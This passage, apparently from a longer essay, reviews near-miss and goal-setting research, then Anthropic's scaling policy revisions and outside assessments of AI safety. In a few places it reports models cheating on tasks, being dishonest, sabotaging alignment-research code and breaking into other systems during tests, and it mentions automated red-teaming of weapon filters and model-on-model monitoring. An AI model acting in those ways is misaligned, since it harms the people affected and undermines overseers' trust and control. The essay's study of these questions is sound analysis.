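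The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly. Only the manager who lost the spacecraft got significantly different ratings. Both students and people from NASA treated a lucky escape as a success.

This is a form of outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated in experiments in 1988. In one of their stories, a doctor performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision as better when the man lived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. The students who were asked whether outcomes should count said that they shouldn't, but they counted them anyway. Aiyer and colleagues found the effect again in 2023 with about 700 participants, so it has much better support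 than the Pangloss effect.

Being lenient with lucky managers endangers safety more than being harsh with unlucky ones, because careless decisions usually turn out fine. If a shortcut causes a disaster one time in 50, people who judge by results will approve of it the other 49 times.

Near misses also affect what people do next. In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated rover on Mars and decide when to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but those who also read about earlier near misses took more risks. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

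Taking comfort from a near miss is not always irrational, since each escape is some evidence that the remaining safeguards work. Suppose a factory's managers expect one serious valve failure every ten years and think half of such failures would cause an explosion, a yearly risk of 5%. Three valves then fail within two years and nothing explodes. The managers might reasonably lower their estimate of the chance that a failure causes an explosion from a half to a fifth. But they should also expect failures more often, perhaps once every three years, which raises the yearly risk to almost 7%. The mistake is to consider only the reassuring evidence. In the rover experiments, even that evidence had little value, because the participants already had the failure data.

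How people see a near miss seems to matter a great deal to the precautions they take afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, which suggest that the system is resilient, and more after those they saw as disasters that almost happened, which suggest that it is vulnerable. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different amounts of expertise.

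Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from being reassured by near misses. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that near misses involving floods and hurricanes made both professional risk experts and the public less cautious. A later experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) included a control group that read about no earlier near miss. People who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than the control group, which is better evidence of complacency than a comparison between two kinds of near miss. Their greater optimism accounted for part of the difference.

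Some people are more prone to the comforting interpretation than others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone usually sees near misses as signs of resilience or of vulnerability. Respondents' scores helped predict how they would respond to a new disaster scenario. An organisation could use such a scale when choosing who reviews its incidents, although questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how somebody will behave on a review panel.

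Most of these results come from imaginary situations. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of real behaviour with less worrying results. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about leaving when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. But these people had taken the precaution and found it unnecessary, and someone who stayed at home and was lucky might draw a different lesson.

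### Hard goals, easy goals and "do your best"

No one in these experiments had to meet a standard. The most direct evidence on whether low standards reduce effort comes from research on goals, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed in 2002 after 35 years of work. They reported that people with specific, difficult goals consistently outperform people who are told to do their best. The average gap ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across reviews, so a typical person with a hard goal does better than about 66% to 79% of people without one. The gap between hard and easy goals was about as large.

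In one of the best-known examples, Latham and Baldes (1975) studied logging truck drivers who had been carrying only about 60% of the legal maximum weight when told to do their best. The researchers gave them a goal of 94%, and within a few months the loads rose to around 90%. The study had no control group, but the change was large and lasted, and the company offered no extra pay for it.

Locke and Latham think "do your best" works poorly as a goal because people can count almost any result as their best. Duties such as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") have the same problem, so a regulator who wants an achievable standard to improve safety should turn it into specific targets.

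Harder goals help only while people think they can reach them. Erez and Zidon (1984) gave 140 technicians and engineers in Israel goals of increasing difficulty. Performance rose with difficulty as long as people accepted the goal, but once they rejected it, harder goals led to worse performance. Hard goals can also get in the way of learning. Kanfer and Ackerman (1989) found that US Air Force trainees who were new to a simulated air traffic control task did worse when they were given a target score early on, apparently because the target distracted them from working out how to do the task.

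*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary et al., 2017) tested extreme goals in a business simulation. A few participants did very well, but many gave up on the assigned goal and either chose a lower one or tried only to avoid bankruptcy. On average, extreme goals did not improve performance over moderate ones, and they made people more willing to take risks. This supports the worry that managers may stop trying if a fixed limit is out of reach.

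People can also lie about having met a goal. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had students form words from letters and check their own work. Students who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those told to do their best, particularly if they had only just missed it. This happened even when no money was at stake.

In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that managers had greatly underestimated such harms. One of their examples was the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Ford rushed it into production with a fuel tank that could catch fire in rear-end crashes. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that such failures show managers choosing goals badly. Locke and Latham were right about the anecdotes, since a disaster at a company with goals doesn't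 show that the goals caused it. But the cheating result comes from a controlled experiment, as does most of the evidence in favour of goals, so it would be inconsistent to trust that evidence and ignore the cheating result.

The main lesson for safety is that it matters who does the measuring. Loggers can't easily fake a truck's weight on a company scale, but a plant that aims for zero reported incidents can reach its goal by leaving incidents unreported. It would then lose information about the near misses it most needs to learn from.

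### From individuals to organisations

The experiments on feelings are a weaker guide to what a company will do than to what a single engineer or manager will do. A safety programme depends on its employees' moods, but also on its budget, its rules, and who has the authority to stop work. A rule that every damaged part must be investigated can still work when everybody feels relaxed, and worried engineers may change nothing if their managers can overrule them.

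The experiments are also short. Students who imagine a bad result work a few minutes longer on puzzles, but this doesn't show that dread can keep people working on a hard problem for ten years. In experiments that McMullen and Markman describe, people who asked themselves whether they had reached their goal took a good mood as a sign to stop, while those who asked whether they were enjoying the task took it as a sign to continue. An occasional reminder that things could have been much worse might therefore help a tired safety team, especially if it also shows that the team's past efforts made a difference.

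Records from real organisations support some of the laboratory results. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the companies and agencies that launch rockets into orbit, and found that they learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. This is close to the experiments' distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses. Airlines weren't randomly assigned their near misses, so other differences between the events may explain part of the result.

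Organisations can also correct for these tendencies. In NASA's records of problems on uncrewed missions, staff reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety more and when more was at stake. The comforting interpretation therefore looks more like something managers can influence than a fixed feature of human nature.

The research on goals is the hardest to apply to a whole industry or field of research. A logging company can set a goal, ask its drivers whether they accept it, and weigh their trucks, but an industry has no manager, and each company may hope that the others will pay to meet the standard. Airlines could learn from one another's accidents partly because government investigators published the causes. Members of a field without such investigators would have to judge the field mostly by what each of them chose to disclose.

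## Anthropic's safety policy: from binding promises to "ambitious, yet achievable" goals

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, dropped a promise to pause its work if it could not make its models safe enough. Instead, it began publishing safety goals that it thought it could reach. This moved its policy from something like a fixed limit towards an achievable standard. Anthropic published both sets of rules, so outsiders can compare them in detail.

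### How the original policy worked

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No AI company had issued such a policy before, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The policy covered catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist group using a model to build a biological weapon. Anthropic listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tested its models for them, and promised matching safeguards for any model that had them. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the change, had four main thresholds.

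| What a model could do | What Anthropic had to have in place |
|---|---|
| Significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | ASL-3: safeguards that withstand persistent misuse, and security against most non-state thieves |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
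| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risk from models with harmful goals was acceptable |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

The security rules protect a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training it. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

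As in the British mining case, the burden of proof was on the company. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it then couldn't provide the safeguards, it would try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

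Anthropic promised to keep risks below a fixed limit, which it called "acceptable levels", but never stated what probability of catastrophe was acceptable. American nuclear regulators had stated such a probability for reactor accidents. Anthropic also said that the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

Anthropic had already begun to loosen its rules. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security rules so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model weights. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. The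 argument is reasonable, but outsiders should look closely when a company relaxes a rule a week before having to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if models could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer have security that can resist most state-backed thieves. On its own, Anthropic promises only to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of misuse.

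The company also stopped promising to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It now promises to delay its work only in some situations that depend on its competitors. In the table, "highly capable" means roughly "able to double the pace of AI progress."

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
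| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor clearly has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The last row resembles Judge Hand's view that a tug owner should copy the more careful operators. But Anthropic makes no promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. None of the rows covers this situation, though it may be the most likely one.

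Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, because the stronger safeguards no longer stay in place by default.

### Adjusting safeguards to what rivals do

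Anthropic's old promise included an exception from the start. The 2023 version exempted the company in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic widened the exception a year later. OpenAI, its main competitor, added a similar clause to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025.

| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards | Conditions |
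|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate the risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It has confirmed that a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At any time, for the strictest safeguards, since it no longer promises them alone | Publish its reasoning and, if rivals' risks play a major role in it, get approval from the board and an independent trust |

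OpenAI's clause has the strictest evidence requirement of the three, because it applies only after a rival has acted. But "more protective than the rival" makes the least careful company the basis for comparison. If that company has almost no safeguards, others could weaken theirs greatly and still be more protective.

The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it may not work when several companies use the same argument. Suppose one careless release creates a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each similar release after it adds half a percentage point. Four more companies could each truthfully say that they added little, but together they would raise the risk from 5% to 7%.

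### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the public cares about the total risk from all companies. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others, and the least careful companies would set the pace.

Suppose the other companies together create an 8% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic adds 1%. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from 9% to 8%. Continuing is safer only if its research, example and lobbying reduce the others' risk by more than one percentage point, or an eighth. If competition from Anthropic makes the others hurry, continuing could easily be worse. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument depends on a counterfactual much less certain than the one for the ozone treaty.

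A second argument is that rigid rules led to poor decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The three-month testing interval had pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests. A more serious problem, according to Williams and Freund, was that declaring a model dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to do so.

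This became a practical problem early in 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out had become difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

Karnofsky's supporters could argue that a threshold nobody can measure is a bad trigger for a pause. A critic could reply that Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was about to be crossed. The criticism of the timing is fair, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish similar analyses every three to six months.

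The third argument is that some of the promises were impossible for any company to keep. Karnofsky wrote that meeting ASL-3 had taken great effort and that security against the most capable states isn't currently possible. A company that expects to break a rule may stop trying to follow it, as people in the experiments stopped trying when they had rejected their goals. This is a good reason to drop requirements that nobody can meet, but a weaker one to drop those that are merely expensive. Anthropic no longer promises to meet either kind unilaterally.

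### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He thanked the company for admitting that it would not keep them, but thought the change would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that many employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. If so, Anthropic's reputation for keeping promises helps it recruit, and some of that benefit came from a promise it later withdrew.

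The exception for rivals' conduct is a partial defence, since anyone who read the whole policy could have known about it. But Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for it.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new rules barely constrain Anthropic. In a second post on version 3.0, he complained that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. A standard can't force a company to do anything difficult if the company relaxes it whenever it becomes hard to meet. NASA's standard for damaged seals loosened in much the same way, although NASA's managers never decided to lower it, whereas Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute.

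The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recommended in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0. It also found that safety policies across the industry had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought that it had three options:

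- Keep the promise and actually pause, which could mean falling behind.
- Keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt the company to call its added risk small even when it wasn't.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They preferred the third option but regretted losing the pause as a signal, because a company that stopped work would get far more attention than one that published a worrying report and carried on. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open. On balance their view is persuasive, but only if the promise was empty. If it gave safety staff at Anthropic more power in arguments with colleagues, it had value even though the company might never have paused.

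### The older worry about a false sense of safety

Some critics had objected to these policies from the beginning. In October 2023, Siméon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, argued that they gave a misleadingly rosy picture of the danger and let companies promise more than they would deliver. Governments might then see less need to regulate.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies that month as a realistic way to get a pause, because companies would agree in advance to stop under specific conditions. Paul Christiano, whose research organisation had helped to develop the idea, argued that voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely. He said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made such regulation harder.

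Events partly support each side. Williams and Freund report that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as Christiano had hoped. But California's law mostly requires companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, so companies still set most of the standard themselves. Hubinger's defence is much weaker now that Anthropic has dropped the promise it depended on. Campos was right that people would believe the policy was more binding than it was.

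### The roadmap and its grades

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable". The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the results for the five February goals that are no longer on the list.

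| Goal | Deadline | Anthropic's confidence | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Met |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High that it would finish the report | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None given | Met, as announced on 8 July |
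| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Partly met, then retired |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The two goals that Anthropic reported in April as met are little evidence of its ambition. One was to begin some projects and the other was to write a report, and it had expected to do both. It had also promised to follow the report with either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none, and in May it announced there would be none. The promise was flawed because either choice would have kept it. A current goal has the same flaw, since it commits Anthropic to publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

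The goal about outside testers is much better. Anthropic uses AI filters to block questions about biological weapons, and pays outsiders who find ways past them. It also built an automated system to look for ways past the filters, and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

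Anthropic set this test in advance, wasn't sure it would succeed, and finished nearly three months early. The comparisons overlap because the same eight questions recur, and the company judged the results itself. Finding a weakness also doesn't fix it. But the test is still the best evidence that the roadmap contains some difficult goals.

The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments for Claude's safety less thoroughly than it intended. It also stopped routine checks on samples of training data, because they had found nothing that its other reviews missed. Stopping the checks may have been a sensible use of staff time, but Anthropic (2026) did not replace the old goal with a new dated one in its October roadmap, even though preventing models from causing harm on their own is one of the roadmap's four main areas.

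Anthropic also postponed one of its security projects, a study of how its work would function on isolated networks. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had done little on the physical security that the project was supposed to include.

Anthropic sets the goals, can change them, and grades its own progress. It publishes the old wording beside the new, so outsiders can see when it weakens a goal. But they can't fully check the largest remaining goal, which is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, because the public roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers.

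### Later versions and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists the changes, some of which made it stricter and others looser:

- **Version 3.1 (April)** made clear that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it, and clarified the threshold for automated AI research.
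- **Version 3.2 (April)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, demand an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (May)** changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, where significant help to an expert team had been enough. But the threshold now covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, where the old one covered only far worse ones.
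- **Version 3.4 (July)** changed the automated research threshold again. It also allowed Anthropic to show complete risk reports to as few as 200 employees, when previously all staff with ordinary clearance could see them.

Crossing the research threshold triggers the promises to delay and, for heavily redacted risk reports, a mandatory outside review. Under version 3.4, AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress did not speed up sharply and the models couldn't replace all of the company's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

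Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, says the Financial Times reported that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. This is thin evidence, and the importance of the activation would depend on which part it involved.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models after several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It also postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security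 and safety work, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Both sides can cite this episode. It shows that a company can pause without having promised to, which supports Karnofsky's view that goals and judgement can replace rigid rules. But it also makes a pause look more feasible than the February argument implied. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, though, and a pause to build security against hostile states might last much longer than this six-week one.

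The pause also ends when Anthropic decides that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei doesn't think voluntary commitments are sufficient, and he called for regulators to have the power to stop unsafe training. In March, Williams and Freund had criticised Anthropic for doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required, and his call partly answers that criticism.

### How to tell whether the goals raised or lowered effort

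Completed goals alone can't show that the roadmap made Anthropic work harder, since the company may have planned to do the same things anyway. Several other kinds of evidence would help.

How often Anthropic misses its goals is one sign of how ambitious they are. If "moderate confidence" means about a 60% chance of success, Anthropic should miss about four in ten of the goals it sets with that confidence. A company that meets all of them over several years is probably choosing easy ones. Only five goals have been finished or retired so far, which is too few to judge.

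Another measure is the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic once estimated that ASL-3 would require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, so it can evidently make such estimates. Williams and Freund suggested that it commit to a minimum level of staffing or spending for the roadmap. If Anthropic published the figures each year, outsiders could see whether the share fell after February 2026. They would still have to allow for other causes, since the November transfers followed the incidents and may have had nothing to do with the roadmap.

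Outsiders could also compare the goals with what other companies already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written policies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, but a policy that matched the best company on every point would have scored 54%. A goal that only matches what a competitor already does is achievable but hardly ambitious.

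The clearest test of the new standard may come in 2027. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early that year. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have security against theft by states by then, or to pause. The roadmap has no date for reaching that level of security, and its main security goal isn't due until July. If the models reach the threshold before that security is in place and Anthropic continues anyway, the new standard will have allowed a risk that the old one prohibited, at least on paper.

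## AI safety as a whole: how outsiders grade the field

Unlike Anthropic, the field of AI safety as a whole has no published goals that outsiders can check its work against, so anyone who grades it has to choose a standard first. Many graders agree on the main facts. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, recent models behave better than older ones on many tests, and nobody has shown how to control an AI system much more capable than people. Their verdicts still range from cautious optimism to outrage.

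Much of the debate is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The greatest worry is superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, because people might be unable to stop it if it had the wrong goals.

### Russell's limit on the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wants numerical limits like those for nuclear plants, thinks the risk of human extinction from AI should be at most 1 in 100 million a year, roughly the chance that an asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony that this risk is close to what the human race would accept as reasonable.

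He explained the number in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He took 1 in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and argued that extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely, which puts the limit between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

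The article compares this with the risks that company leaders have given: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. The leaders gave total probabilities, mostly without saying over how many years, while Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is yearly. Dividing 25% by that limit therefore doesn't show that AI is 25 million times too dangerous. The table spreads each total evenly over a period and shows how many times higher the resulting yearly risk is than Russell's limit.

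| Total risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million times | 350,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 25% | 2.8 million times | 950,000 times | 290,000 times |

Russell's ratio therefore fits the leaders' figures if the leaders were thinking of the next several decades. With the stricter limit of 1 in a billion, every number in the table would be ten times higher. Amodei's 25% covers catastrophic harm in general, not just extinction, so his figure for extinction alone may be lower.

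The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended his company's promise to pause, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. That is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

All these figures are guesses, and some are very loose. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, giving a range of 10% to 90%. It also quotes Paul Christiano's estimate of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete, but the date of that arrival is unknown. Which estimate is right makes little difference to whether AI meets Russell's limit. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, AI would still be a thousand times over the limit.

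The nuclear comparison is the weak part of Russell's argument. The American goal for severe core damage is one event per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, which is a thousand times looser than the figure he started from. If he had started from that goal and taken the same steps, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year, and a 1% yearly risk would still be at least a thousand times too high.

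On the other hand, requiring extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown is very lenient. The meltdown at Three Mile Island released little radiation, whereas extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent all later generations. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 100 million a year, expected deaths among people now alive would be about 80 a year, and each person's risk would be a hundredth of the level British regulators call broadly acceptable. Russell's limit is easier to defend with these figures than by analogy with meltdowns.

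A company would struggle to show that it met the limit. Nuclear analysts can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a superintelligence could go wrong. A government that enforced the limit today would in effect ban superintelligence. Russell might accept that, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban. He has also asked governments to set an acceptable risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Limits on smaller and more frequent accidents would be easier to check.

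A limit set by governments would at least bind every company at once. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that any who did so alone would lose their market to rivals and be removed by angry investors. But a fixed limit is much less useful for judging progress. If companies cut the risk from 1% a year to 0.1%, they would prevent about 72 million expected deaths a year and still be 100,000 times over the limit.

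### How hard the problem might be

Some people think the field deserves more credit because its problem is so hard. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult AI safety might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check.

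A rough estimate from early 2026 tried to place AI safety on this scale by counting years of full-time work.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 | Reasonably safe engines |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | Six Moon landings |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000 to 6,000 | Unsolved |
| AI safety, since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 | Perhaps 10% to 20% done |

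By this estimate, AI safety is probably harder than steam engine safety but easier than Apollo. The figure of 10% to 20% is a judgement based on a survey of recent progress and doesn't follow from the table. If it is right, the whole job will take between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. The low end matches the steam engine, and the high end is a thirteenth of Apollo. The estimate also found that at the current pace researchers probably won't finish before superintelligence arrives. It came with a recommendation to more than double the field's growth rate.

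These numbers deserve little confidence. AI chatbots produced most of the person-year figures, and two chatbots gave barely overlapping ranges for the work on AI safety. Counting effort may also be the wrong method. Mathematicians have spent less time on P versus NP than engineers spent on safe boilers, yet few people would call it the easier problem. If alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, most of the work so far may not count towards the total.

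Uncertainty about how hard alignment is makes it almost impossible to set a standard that adjusts for difficulty. Suppose a competent field would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe if the problem were easy and a 50% risk if it were very hard. A field that left a 10% risk would have left five times the expected risk in the first case and a fifth of it in the second. Alignment, unlike heart surgery, has no earlier cases that could show how hard the problem is.

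As with the delayed operations at Bristol, outsiders shouldn't grade the field more leniently for difficulties that its own companies create, for instance by leaving researchers less time to work on alignment.

Companies could fail even if alignment turns out to be easy. Hubinger has written that if it only requires training away faults that are easy to detect, he expects companies to manage it, though failing would be especially embarrassing. Others are less confident, because a company that made a serious mistake with a superintelligence might not get a second try. Steam engineers could learn from accidents that killed a few people at a time. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, apparently forgot the brakes and is said to have driven it into a wall, but his successors could add them.

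This could happen in two ways. Methods that worked on one model might fail on the next, more capable one because of problems researchers could have fixed if they had noticed them in time. Or a company might know what to do and skip it to stay ahead of a competitor. One critic who made this argument guessed that the risk of extinction would be about 10% even if alignment turned out to be easy and the methods carried over to superintelligence. The second failure doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, so we can't infer much about its likelihood from a low position on Olah's scale.

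### Better models and higher stakes

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. They still cheat on tasks, are sometimes dishonest, and give in to people who try to trick them.

A hypothetical example shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, and people give it a million tasks a year, so it commits 100 harmful acts. The next year the rate falls by half, and the company could truthfully report that its model had become twice as safe. But people now give the model four million tasks, so it commits 200 harmful acts. If the new tasks are also more important, such as running a power grid instead of drafting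 emails, the harm more than doubles.

Barak is most encouraged that people can use models to monitor other models, because he sees little sign of models secretly colluding against their developers. He is most worried that governments and institutions are not preparing for biological attacks, cyberattacks or job losses. He would therefore grade technical researchers much higher than society as a whole.

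Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He argued in January 2026 that alignment is unsolved but increasingly looks solvable. Since his years at OpenAI, he has favoured building an AI system just good enough to do alignment research, then using it to help align more capable ones. He thinks this can work partly because checking research is usually easier than producing it.

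There are several replies to this plan:

- Barak doubts that researchers are missing just one clever idea that an AI could supply. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments, and companies will be giving AI more dangerous jobs in the meantime.
- Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that the hardest part of the problem, supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, has mostly not arrived yet.
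- The assistant itself may be badly aligned. In experiments, such models have sabotaged code meant for alignment research.
- Nobody has tried the plan on a superintelligence, and if it fails there may be nobody left to try another one.

All of them could accept the same test results, but they disagree about how much good behaviour in today's models reveals about much more capable ones. Leike's optimism is plausible for systems that people can still check, but much less so for systems they can't. Optimism about the problem also doesn't imply a high opinion of the companies. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had been given less priority than products, and a company has less excuse for neglecting alignment if the problem is as solvable as he thinks.

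### Dignity and luck

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, proposed a standard for people who expect to fail. On April Fools' Day 2022, he wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive and should aim to "die with dignity". He was mostly serious. By his standard, people earn dignity by improving humanity's odds of survival, even if the odds stay terrible.

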